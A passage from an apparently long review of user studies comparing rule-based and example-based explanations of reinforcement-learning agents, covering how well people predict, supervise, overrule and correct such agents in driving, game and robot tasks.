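Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues. In that study, people preferred cases closer to the boundary between two decisions when the decisions were about treating bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not when they were about blood alcohol. Doyle and colleagues suggested that people need more help when it is less obvious how each factor affects the outcome.

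### Examples that make errors look reasonable

Examples can also change how people judge a mistake after they have noticed it. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) studied a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. They explained its answers by showing similar images from its training data. If the network read a badly written 9 as a 4, for example, the explanation would show training images of 4s that closely resembled that 9.

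The examples did not affect how people judged correct answers, but they made errors seem less incorrect. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same result from two similar experiments with 349 people. It also found that people trusted the network less, and judged it less correct and less reasonable, once its error rate rose above 4%.

This may help someone who wants to understand an error, because the similar images show how the network could have confused the two digits, but it could be a problem for someone deciding whether the network is good enough to use, because a 9 read as a 4 is still wrong. The task was also unusually easy to check. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) points out that participants were familiar with the digits and could recognise an error without the explanation. People who cannot read the image themselves might respond differently.

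### More recent comparisons

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) compared the formats in two larger studies. With advice from an AI system, 659 people identified handwritten digits and 665 decided whether reviews were positive or negative. Examples were the most persuasive kind of explanation in both tasks, even when the advice was wrong. The effects of rules varied with the task and with how uncertain the system was. These results make it more likely that the difference in persuasion in the insulin study, which narrowly missed statistical significance, was real.

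Rules had a clearer advantage in a harder task. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, the same four researchers had 184 people decide whether to buy or sell stocks on a simulated trading platform. When the system was confident in its prediction, people made more correct decisions with rules than with examples. Rules also made people more likely to agree with the system when it was right.

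*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* did not find such an advantage for loan applications. Unlike the insulin and everyday-question studies, it used explanations that software generated from a working model. The rules came from Anchors, a method that searches for a condition under which the model gives the same answer at least 95% of the time. The examples were the three most similar applications in the training data, each with the model's decision. The 288 participants were divided among six conditions, and each decided on eight applications after eight practice rounds with feedback.

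The system was right on five of the eight applications, although participants were told it was 83% accurate. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's decisions. In the group given rules, 12 people found them useful and easy to understand, and 12 found them hard to understand or missed the reasoning behind them. In the group given examples, 11 people found them easy and quick to use, and 11 wanted more detail and found them hard to trust fully.

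Counterfactuals came closest to significantly improving decisions in this study (p = .0149, against a stricter threshold of .01), although people found them harder to understand than feature scores. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found a similar mismatch in a study of software that predicts how a business process will turn out. Participants rated rules as the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, but counterfactuals improved their performance more.

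### From single pieces of advice to an agent's behaviour

The small groups limit what we can conclude from the null results, even about advice. With 15 people per group, a difference between two groups must be about one standard deviation, which is large, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 36 per group, the difference must be about two thirds of a standard deviation. The insulin and everyday-question studies could easily have missed smaller benefits of either format.

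The positive result for rules may not transfer fully to trained agents either. In the insulin study, one factor decided each piece of advice, and people had to pick it from a list of three. A trained agent may respond to a weighted sum of several inputs, as in the pendulum rules from *ORCAID*, or to features without names, such as F13 in Ms. Pac-Man. People given a rule about F13 could name the deciding factor without knowing anything useful about the game.

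A small misunderstanding can also matter more when decisions follow one another. Someone who believes the car brakes above 54 instead of 50 will correctly predict that it accelerates at 20, 30 and 40, and would score well on a test with randomly chosen speeds. But the car spends most of a long drive close to its threshold, so the same person would be wrong about how fast it travels. The advice experiments could not reveal this kind of error because each situation was independent of the one before.

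Each example in the insulin study showed a past dose in one situation and its outcome, while a clip of an agent can show ten decisions and where they led. We therefore can't infer much about video clips from the study's poor results for examples.

Over-reliance on an agent is also harder to measure. In the insulin and loan studies, researchers could compare each participant's choice with a correct answer. But whether a car was right to brake may depend on what happens twenty steps later, so a passenger who trusts the car too much may not find out for some time. More than one action may also be acceptable.

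The explanations in the insulin study also matched the system exactly, because the researchers wrote both. Even when the system used the wrong temperature threshold, its rule gave that threshold accurately, so an attentive participant could have noticed that the mistakes occurred between 26°C and 31°C. Explanations of trained agents are less dependable. The one-fork tree for the car puts the threshold at 54, and the recorded case nearest to a car braking at 53 is one in which the car accelerated. If these explanations persuade people as easily as the insulin examples did, people could trust the agent more while being wrong about what it does.

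## How well do people predict an RL agent from its rules or from examples?

People predict a policy's next actions better from a decision tree than from the same rules written as text. They identify an agent's goal better from a video of similar past behaviour than from a heat map or a sentence about its next action. But these findings come from separate experiments with different questions, and none compared an agent's rules with examples of the same agent's behaviour.

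### One set of driving rules in four layouts

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, asked 231 people to predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane highway. The car's policy was a decision tree with seven forks and eight leaves. Each participant saw the policy as a tree diagram, text generated from a template, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a program of if-else statements. All four versions contained the same rules, so the study compared media rather than formats.

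The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants watched the car drive for a minute. They then saw four eight-second clips and, after each one, chose the car's next set of actions from five options. One option, for example, was moving right and speeding up. They also rated their confidence.
2. They answered the same four questions again, this time with the rules on the screen.
3. They rated how useful and easy to use the explanation was, and how much they trusted it.

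The main score combines correctness with confidence:

score = sum of c × δ with the rules − sum of c × δ without the rules

For each question, δ is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and c runs from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). Someone who replaces a moderately confident wrong answer (−0.6) with a very confident right one (0.8) gains 1.4 points. The highest possible score is 8.

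With the diagram, people answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than with the template text. Compared with the simplified text, scores were 2.5 points higher with the diagram and 1.4 points higher with the program.

A diagram probably helps because each fork rules out half of the remaining tree, so a reader reaches the action after three comparisons. With text, the reader first has to find the sentences that apply. One participant said the diagram drew attention to the other car that mattered most to the decision.

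People's ratings did not match their performance. They rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the diagram or the program, and found the program harder to use than the other three layouts. Trust did not differ significantly between layouts. Each person saw only one layout, so these comparisons are between groups and don't show which layout people would prefer after trying more than one.

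The simplified text did relatively better among people with little computing experience, while the diagram and the program did better as experience rose. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. However, only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, about 12 per layout, and they assessed it themselves.

In the opening video, some participants saw the car reach a finish line and others saw it crash, although the car followed the same policy in both cases. Those who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the system but predicted the car's actions as well as the others did.

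A person wrote the car's policy, although Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) describe the car as a reinforcement learning agent. They took the tree from 200 highway policies that Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues had collected online for *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022). Contributors looked at pictures of the road and filled in an empty tree from a fixed list of conditions and actions. The 2022 system can then improve such a tree through reinforcement learning, but the 2024 experiment used one that a person had specified.

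This probably made the policy easier to understand than many learned ones. Its conditions came from a list written for people, with no unnamed features like F13 in the Ms. Pac-Man tree. The rules were also the policy itself, so participants did not have to deal with a surrogate's mistakes.

### Calculating an agent's action by hand

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested rules that an agent had learned. Their method trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning and puts a short formula in each leaf. In one leaf of their LunarLander tree, the main engine's setting is 0.2 plus 2.1 times the lander's angle.

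In the user study, 34 people received a driving policy and a list of input values, and calculated what the policy would do. They did this three times each with a decision tree, a paragraph containing the tree's rules, and a neural network. Each output had two parts, acceleration and lane change, so the highest possible score for each model was six.

People were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < .05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both more interpretable (p < .001 for each comparison). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or ratings.

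Several things could explain why the diagram had no advantage over text this time. The paragraph had a separate part for each leaf, with the conditions first and the action last, so a reader could check one part at a time. Participants also received the inputs as numbers, whereas those in the highway study had to judge the traffic from a video. With only 34 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

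Participants did not improve with practice. They were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt with each model, and Paleja and colleagues suggest that they may have tired later or that the first questions may have been easier. Participants who saw a picture of the traffic were slightly less accurate than those who did not. A picture should help someone trying to understand how a car drives, so participants were probably concentrating on the arithmetic.

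The neural network is also a weak baseline, because few developers would give a passenger a network's weights as an explanation. A comparison with another kind of explanation of the same driving, such as clips, would be more relevant.

Qian and colleagues showed 50 participants four states from Ms. Pac-Man and a surrogate for a PPO agent, a decision tree extracted from it, and asked which action the tree would choose. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, but a person who reads the tree perfectly will still mispredict the agent wherever the two disagree.

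It is also unclear which tree the participants used. The published tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, and most of these values are in the thousands. The questions may therefore belong to a different version of the tree.

Whichever tree the study used, participants could compare the value 6,909 with a threshold without knowing what the feature measured. A high score would show that they could follow the diagram, but not that they could predict what Ms. Pac-Man would do when a ghost appeared. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how well people would have done without the tree.

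### Predicting failure from prototypes

The experiments with prototypes were about predicting whether an agent would succeed rather than what it would do next. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, the paper that introduced PW-Net, people given prototypes had better-calibrated trust and performed better at their task than people given standard explanations or none. Trust is well calibrated if people expect the agent to succeed where it does and fail where it does.

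Vamshi and Yang ran a similar test of the prototypes their software selected. They showed 20 scenes from a car racing game to two groups of 25 people. One group saw a prototype image for each action, such as braking. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, and the car drove safely in all of them. Both groups gave these scenes similar ratings, so the prototypes made no clear difference in familiar situations.

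The other ten came from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. The group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the group with prototypes gave lower, more accurate ratings. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures, but they report no significance tests.

The design also makes it hard to know what people learned about the car. The car was safe in every familiar scene and failed in every unfamiliar one, so participants could answer perfectly by distrusting any road that looked new. The prototypes may have made this easier simply by showing what the ordinary track looked like. Random pictures from the ordinary game might have helped as much, even if they gave no information about when the car brakes.

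Recognising that a situation is new can still help a passenger, because an obstacle unlike anything in the prototypes is a good reason to be ready to take over. But a passenger who takes over on every unfamiliar road will also interrupt the car when it would have coped. To measure these unnecessary takeovers, the test would have to include unfamiliar scenes in which the car drives safely. It would also have to include failures on familiar roads, which passengers are least likely to expect.

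The comparison group's instructions may also have contributed to the difference. These participants were told that the car had practised in millions of simulations, which is a reason to trust it, and they had no pictures that might have made them doubt whether the practice covered red obstacles.

### Deciding when to take control

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), people supervised an agent. Critical states are situations where the choice of action matters a great deal, much like the moments HIGHLIGHTS selects. In a Pong experiment, some participants saw a policy's critical states, while a comparison group read only that the policy won 95% of its games. Participants then looked at new states and decided whether to take control in each one.

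Taking control was correct if the person considered the state critical and the policy either did not treat it as critical or chose the wrong action. This test is more practical than asking for a trust rating, because a person can trust an agent the right amount on average and still intervene at the wrong moments. For example, someone who knows that an agent wins 95% of its games may not know where it goes wrong in the other 5%.

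The researchers also varied the kind of mistake participants saw. A policy could treat an unimportant state as critical, overlook a critical one, or recognise a critical state but choose the wrong action. An agent that treats too many states as critical may still act well, but one that overlooks a critical state may need a supervisor's help there.

Tambwekar and Gombolay report that the study found critical states helped people recognise the better of two policies, but point out that it did not test whether people could predict a policy's actions. For example, someone may choose the safer of two cars without being able to say what either will do at the next junction.

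Explanations that use neither rules nor cases can help people predict a self-driving car. Kenny (2024) describes CW-Net, which explains the decisions of the car's planning software through concepts that people understand. The researchers tested it in a real car instead of a simulation and found that the explanations helped the human driver predict the car's behaviour and adjust to it. MIT News reported in September 2026 that the work had appeared in *Nature*. The work did not settle whether rules or cases would help a driver more.

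### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each energy pill or blue ghost. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to lose a life quickly.

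The 100 participants saw a game screen and an explanation of one agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. One was a video of what the agent had done in a similar past situation. Another described, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two, a sentence naming the next action and a saliency map, covered only that action. The video is case-based, but none of the four is rule-based.

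The table shows how often people identified the goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. "Confident answers" are those that people marked as confident or very confident. The last column shows people's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
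| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The videos' advantage came from many participants, not a few unusually good ones. With videos, 44 people got at least three of the four questions right, compared with five to nine people for each of the other explanations. About five people in 100 would get that many right by guessing.

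Even so, people confused goals that led to similar behaviour. They recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69% of the time, but the one that ate dots only about 41% of the time. More people mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent than identified it correctly. Both agents travel around the maze eating things, and a short clip may not show the point where their routes diverge.

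Accuracy with the forecasts also depended on the goal. People recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. They recognised the other three goals about 30% of the time on average, not much better than guessing. Someone who knew the reward formulas could have recognised the survival agent from its steady half point per step, but few participants seem to have done so.

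With the next-action text, people recognised the survival agent 46.5% of the time, but this may be because they guessed survival most often. They chose it in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100. Someone who ignored the explanations and guessed survival 36% of the time would get about 36% of the survival questions right and still have an overall accuracy of 25%.

Saliency maps led people towards particular wrong answers, and the most common choice was incorrect for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, people most often thought it was trying to eat dots. The map showed which parts of the screen influenced the agent, but participants had to guess why. A bright patch around a ghost could mean that the agent was avoiding it, chasing it or trying to be caught.

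### Confidence and accuracy

People rated the next-action text almost as highly as the videos for understanding, but identified the goal far less often with the text. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although these had the second-highest accuracy. Developers who chose an explanation by asking users which one they understood could easily have picked the next-action text.

Confidence in individual answers was somewhat more informative, but only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for answers marked "unconfident" to 60% for those marked "very confident". With the next-action text, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time. More than half of all answers with that text were marked confident or very confident, though people were right about as often as if they had guessed.

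This overconfidence is understandable, because "Ms. Pac-Man moves left" is a clear sentence and a participant can usually think of a goal that fits it, even though moving left may fit all four goals. People who took longer over these questions were more often right, and Towers and colleagues suggest that they were imagining how the action could serve each goal. For the other three explanations, correct and incorrect answers took similar amounts of time.

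The agents and the survey may have caused some of the errors. The agents sometimes made moves that were poor for achieving their goals, which would make even an accurate explanation confusing. Several participants did not fully understand the task or the explanations, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. But every participant used all four explanations in random order, so these problems are unlikely to account for the whole difference between the explanations.

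### Comparing agents with different strategies

Huber, Weitz and colleagues, who adapted HIGHLIGHTS to deep networks, showed participants clips of Ms. Pac-Man agents. The clips showed either important moments or random ones, with or without a saliency map over the picture. Participants who saw important moments understood the agents significantly better. Adding the maps made no significant difference in most cases, though there was some evidence that they helped participants see which information an agent relied on.

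That fits the goal-identification results. A saliency map can help someone identify what influenced an action, but people usually need to see what happened afterwards to know its purpose. A clip of Ms. Pac-Man eating an energy pill and turning towards a blue ghost already suggests the purpose, so the map adds less.

Towers and colleagues describe two other studies that used agents with different rewards. Septon and colleagues gave people explanations that combined policy summaries with reward decomposition, which people used to choose the better of two agents. Huber, Demmler and colleagues showed people counterfactual images, and people then picked the two sources of reward, such as dots, pills or ghosts, that mattered most to the agent.

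As in the goal-identification study, people in both studies were often confident but wrong. The three tasks differ in difficulty, though. A person choosing the better of two agents can succeed by noticing one bad move, and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Naming an agent's goal or its main rewards requires a more specific idea of what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

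The diagram's advantage over the simplified text was about 31 percentage points in the highway study, and the videos' advantage over guessing was 28 points in Ms. Pac-Man. These figures are not directly comparable because they measure different kinds of knowledge against different baselines.

Suppose the car from the earlier examples also received the speed limit as an input. A reader of the rule "brake above 50" could predict every action on roads with a limit of 50 without knowing whether the car brakes to avoid fines or to save fuel. A clip of the car staying at 50 after the limit rose to 80 would suggest that it was saving fuel, but the viewer might still not know the exact speed at which it brakes.

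A fuller set of rules could also reveal the goal. Only the car that avoids fines, not the one that saves fuel, would need a rule that mentions the limit. A rule like "if a ghost is blue, move towards it" would point to the agent that hunts ghosts, but a rule about F13 would not. Towers and colleagues tested neither kind of rule, so the videos' success is not evidence that cases are better than rules for identifying goals.

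In the three studies of rule-based explanations, participants could read the rules while they answered, so their main difficulty was finding the correct answer in them. The insulin study was harder because participants had to remember the rules, and there the rules did not significantly improve prediction. A driver with two seconds to react is more like the participants in the insulin study, because the driver would have no time to read the car's decision tree even if it were displayed.

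The videos also stayed available during the questions, but they did not state the answer. Part of their advantage came from showing several steps of behaviour, whereas the next-action text described only one. A single past screen labelled "moved left" would also be a case-based explanation, but it might be no more helpful than the text. The number of steps cannot fully explain the videos' advantage, because the reward forecasts covered 40 steps and did much worse. A viewer can see what Ms. Pac-Man is chasing in a video but has to infer it from a chart of rewards.

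Prediction scores also depend on the mix of situations tested. In the car's log, someone who always answers "accelerate" without seeing any explanation is right in 75% of states. That is higher than people scored with the videos, but it would not help anyone who needed to know when the car brakes. In the goal-identification study, each goal was correct equally often, so always giving the same answer would score only 25%.

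The highway experiment comes closest to a direct comparison of rules and cases. Participants first answered questions using only videos of the car, then answered the same questions using the same videos and the rules. Any improvement could come from the rules or from answering the questions a second time, and the experiment can't separate the two because no group repeated the questions without the rules. It also had no group that used the rules alone, so it can't show how rules compare with videos.

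## Which format helps people correct an agent?

Rules let people make an exact change to an agent, but only if the agent runs on those rules. Clips of the agent's behaviour help people judge whether a change has worked. These findings come from separate experiments, none of which tested both rules and cases as ways for people to correct the same agent.

Correcting an agent can mean overruling one of its decisions, changing its policy, or judging whether a change made it better. If a passenger brakes when a self-driving car does not, the passenger has overruled the car, but it will make the same choice next time unless someone changes its policy. Someone then has to check that the new policy isn't worse on other roads.

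### Overruling a robot's advice

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) studied a simulated reconnaissance robot that learned by reinforcement learning. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) summarises the experiment. Participants searched 45 locations with the robot, which entered each one first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. The robot relied on a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Entering a dangerous location without the gear always meant death, but participants also had an incentive to finish quickly.

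The robot represented its current policy as a decision tree. One group received only its recommendations. A second group also received a reason taken from the path through the tree, for example that the sensors had detected traces of dangerous chemicals. A third group received the recommendations, the reason and a message about the robot's learning, based on how the tree had changed after the latest result. One such message stated that the robot had been wrong about a building and had updated its model, but would make the same recommendation if it got the same readings again.

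People who received both the reason and the learning message followed the robot more often and made more correct choices than the other two groups. They followed it more mainly when it advised them not to wear the gear.

This does not show that people became better at spotting bad advice. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reused the data and report that the robot made the same five mistakes for everyone, two of them deadly. Always following the robot would therefore have produced 40 correct choices out of 45, but participants averaged about 29. At least ten of the average participant's roughly 16 errors must have come from rejecting good advice. An explanation could raise the number of correct choices just by making people more obedient, as explanations did with the insulin advice. To find out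 whether people learned when to overrule the robot, the researchers would have to report choices on its five mistakes separately.

The robot's explanations also mixed the two formats. The path through a tree is a rule, but participants read it as a sentence about the current readings, and the learning message referred to a particular building. So the benefit can't be credited to rules alone.

An earlier experiment by the same team gives better evidence of what might help people overrule a robot. That robot made recommendations using a probabilistic planning model instead of reinforcement learning. One version had a faulty camera that missed threats such as gunmen. It was right 80% of the time, and people who worked with it made better decisions when they received better explanations. Some of these explanations listed what each sensor had detected. If the camera detects no gunmen but the next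 room contains one, a person has reason to discount the camera but still trust the chemical sensor.

People's ratings of a robot are a poor substitute for counting their correct decisions. In Gurney and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the robot made the same recommendations to everyone. Yet each additional correct choice a person made was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, after controlling for how often they followed the robot and which explanation they received.

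### Reading a teammate's rules during a task

Overruling an agent also requires noticing the problem in time, and reading an explanation takes attention away from the task. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues measured this effect in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), using the video game Minecraft. A person and a robot worked together on a house with 89 parts. The robot gathered and crafted materials, but only the person could build.

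The robot's policy consisted of two decision trees with four leaves each. The robot used the first to infer what the person was doing and the second to choose its next action based on that inference. The researchers designed both trees by hand, so the rules were the policy itself, but the robot had not learned them.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions when it paused every two minutes. They saw no explanation, a short phrase about what the robot was doing, or the trees with the active path highlighted. Both the phrase and the trees helped people understand how the robot made decisions. Only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next, compared with no explanation.

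In the second experiment, 30 people had to build the house while the explanations were on the screen. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts according to how quickly they had built the house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree was not significantly better than no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the screen showed both of the robot's trees than when it showed only the one for its actions.

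The information that helped observers predict the robot therefore stopped helping once they had their own work to do. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a reasonable idea of what a helpful robot would do, so they gained little from reading about it. The difference between novices and experts is less certain because the researchers split the participants after noticing two clusters in the building times. Both groups rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree.

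*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) reports a similar test with a learned policy. The agent played Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soups together. One part of the policy chose subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another carried them out. The researchers turned the chosen subtasks into short messages. Fourteen participants read the messages, ten heard them, and another 14 received none. Announcing every choice had overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the system waited at least six seconds between messages and sent them only at useful moments, such as when the person was blocking the agent's path.

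The messages did not significantly improve team scores, which averaged 114 with messages and 125 without. People who heard the messages improved by about 11 points per session, those who read them by 8, and those who received none by 5, but these differences were not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that 38 people were too few to detect effects of this size. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later sessions.

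### Editing a teammate's rules

In these two studies, people could adapt to the agent but not change it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) instead let people edit an agent's rules between rounds of Overcooked. The agent had learned a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. The tree's inputs were 13 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, such as what each player was holding, and each leaf gave probabilities for actions such as "get an onion".

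The researchers trained trees with 256 leaves because smaller ones learned poorly. They then removed branches that no state could reach, including those that repeated a condition from higher up. The pruned trees had two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other, and the agent's behavior did not change.

A barrier divided the first kitchen, so the players had to pass each other ingredients. In the second, they could cook separately or cooperate on soups with mixed ingredients, which earned 50 points instead of 30. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each kitchen.

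| Group | What happened between rounds | Could see the tree | Improved significantly in the second kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | The person edited the tree | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining | The agent retrained using the person's recent play | Yes | Yes |
| Viewing | The person looked at the unchanged tree | Yes | No |
| Hidden tree | Nothing changed | No | No |
| Neural network | Nothing changed | No | No |

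People in the editing group could add or remove forks, choose which facts the tree tested, and change the actions and their probabilities. They could make the tree up to four forks deep and had no time limit.

The people who worked with the trees started with a weaker teammate than the neural network group. With simulated partners, the trees had averaged 315 points in the first kitchen and 171 in the second, while the networks had averaged 403 and 295. For comparison, two scripted players scored 306 in the second kitchen when they worked separately and 408 when they cooperated.

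In the first kitchen, the neural network group had significantly higher best scores than all the other groups, and no group improved significantly over the four rounds. But several people in the editing group beat the neural network group's highest score in the third and fourth rounds.

Editing was more useful in the second kitchen, where the editing group had significantly higher best scores than the viewing group. The editing and neural network groups did not differ significantly, but each had ten people, so the study could have missed a large difference. No group came close to the 408 points scored by the scripted cooperating pair.

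Seeing the tree without being able to change it had no measurable benefit over playing with the same tree hidden. The editing group's advantage therefore probably came from changing the rules, though that group also spent more time thinking about strategy between rounds.

In the second kitchen, editing helped people more if they were familiar with decision trees. Participants gave the editing interface an average usability score of 58, with some scores above 75 and others below 35. They were 18 to 32 years old and mostly came from university engineering courses, so a wider public might find the interface harder.

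The retraining group provides a rough comparison with correction by cases. After each round, the system updated a model of the person from records of their play, then trained the agent with this simulated partner for five minutes. It kept the old policy if the new one did worse. Both the editing and retraining groups improved in the second kitchen, and Paleja and colleagues report no significant difference between their final-round scores there. People in the editing group felt they worked with the agent more smoothly. People in the retraining group did not choose examples to correct the agent, so the comparison does not show how well deliberate demonstrations would have worked.

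### Editing the policy or a copy of it

Edits to the tree in the kitchen changed the agent's behavior because the tree was its policy. A surrogate only describes the agent, so editing it doesn't change what the agent does. For example, the one-fork tree extracted from the car's network splits at a speed of 54. If a developer lowers this threshold to 30 to slow the car down, the car will brake above 30 if the tree is driving, but will still accelerate at speeds up to 50 if the network is.

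The edit also makes the surrogate a worse explanation. It now brakes at 40 and 48, two of the four recorded speeds, while the network still accelerates at both, so its fidelity falls from 100% to 50%. A passenger who read the edited tree would wrongly expect the car to slow down near a school.

The developer has to retrain the network to make it follow the new rule. One way is to reverse the roles in VIPER, so that the network learns to imitate the edited tree. Another is to change the reward so that the car loses points for driving above 30. With either method, the network may learn the rule imperfectly, so the developer still has to test it. The developer could also let the edited tree drive instead of the network, but the car would then lose any skill that the tree had failed to copy.

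Even when the rule is the policy, people who edit it can predict the agent's next action but not all the consequences of the edit. A car that brakes above 30 will also brake on a motorway, because its only input is its speed. In the first kitchen, the editing group's scores dropped after the first round before rising again. Participants knew exactly what they had changed, but still had to learn how the new rules would work with their own way of playing.

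### Correcting an agent with examples

Someone who cannot write a rule may still be able to show the agent what it should have done. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After watching it play, people went back through its moves and supplied a better action wherever they disagreed.

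The system did not retrain the agent on these corrections. It had a bank of six policies, each trained with a different reward, and compared those closest to the current one. For each candidate it calculated

agreement = number of corrected states in which the policy takes the person's preferred action

and proposed the policy with the highest agreement.

In one group, the system adopted every proposed policy automatically. The new policy scored better than the old one on the corrected board in 74% of comparisons, but had a better average over 18 boards in only 65%. Corrections made in one situation were therefore less reliable in others, even though the system chose among fully trained policies.

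For example, suppose a passenger corrects the car at speed 40 by braking, and the bank contains three policies: "brake above 25", "brake above 35" and "always brake". All three agree with the correction. If the passenger then has the car accelerate at 20, that rules out only "always brake". If the passenger had edited a rule instead, it would have contained the exact threshold from the start.

The effect of an example is even harder to foresee when the agent learns from it directly. In the earlier policy with two weights, a demonstration of braking at 40 has an influence of 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 on braking at speed 40, 25 at speed 60 and 9 at speed 20. It therefore affects braking more at 60, a speed the passenger never mentioned, than at 40, and it also makes the car more likely to brake at 20. A large network can transfer a correction between situations in ways nobody can work out by hand.

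Developers can also correct an agent by removing examples. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka and colleagues used the method to find experiences that were harming poorly performing agents. Performance improved when they switched off the influence of those experiences. Because the method estimates each experience's effect, a developer does not have to guess from a recording which ones are harmful.

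Such guesses can easily be wrong, because an experience that records a failure may be what taught the agent to avoid it. The simulated car in *D'BEAST*, for instance, never completed its full task after researchers replayed its training without its mistakes. Suppose our car's log contains two drives at 60, one that led to a fine and one that didn't because the speed camera was broken. Deleting the drive with the fine, which looks like the bad experience, would make speeding seem more rewarding. The developer should delete the drive without a fine instead.

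### Checking whether a correction worked

People who have just corrected an agent may assume that it has improved. In the grid experiment, Solomon and colleagues tested whether clips could counter this assumption. They told all 280 participants that updates could make the agent better or worse. Over five rounds, participants gave corrections and the system proposed a new policy. One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

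These three groups saw the policies play on different boards. One group saw the board it had just corrected, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

People who saw this contrasting board were best at choosing the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. The benefit was largest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, they correctly kept the old policy 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the corrected board again.

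People who saw the corrected board again were better at judging the agent's performance on that board. When an update had improved the agent, they made the right choice for that board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the contrasting board. But checking a correction only where it was made can miss problems it causes elsewhere. A passenger who teaches a car to slow down outside a school will be pleased to see it do so on the next drive past, but may not notice that it now drives too slowly on the motorway.

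After five rounds, the agents chosen with contrasting boards averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for those chosen with random boards and 8.11 for those updated automatically. Participants then decided whether to let the agent play a round that affected their pay or play it themselves. In the contrasting-board group alone, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. This suggests that this group had a better idea of when to rely on the agent.

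Participants did not rate the contrasting clips as more satisfying. People who saw the corrected board again agreed more strongly that the clips had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. They were probably right, but seeing the effect of a correction on one board is not enough to judge the whole policy.

The method for choosing the contrasting board would be difficult to use outside an experiment. Solomon and colleagues scored both policies with the same reward formula that participants had to judge by. A system that had this formula could reject harmful updates without asking anyone. When nobody can write down what the user wants, the system would need another way to choose the board, such as finding one where the two policies take different actions.

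A single contrasting case can also give the wrong impression. Suppose a new policy gains one point on each of 17 boards but loses six on the eighteenth. It is 11 points better overall, but the contrasting case, the eighteenth board, shows only the loss. Several clips, or a statement of how often each policy does better, would give a fairer picture.

The study compared different ways of choosing cases, so it does not show whether a rule would have worked better. For the car, a message such as "the braking threshold has changed from 50 to 35" would reveal the problem on the motorway without a clip. The reconnaissance robot gave similar messages about changes in its tree, but participants in that experiment were not asked to accept or reject an update.

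### Asking for clips with a rule

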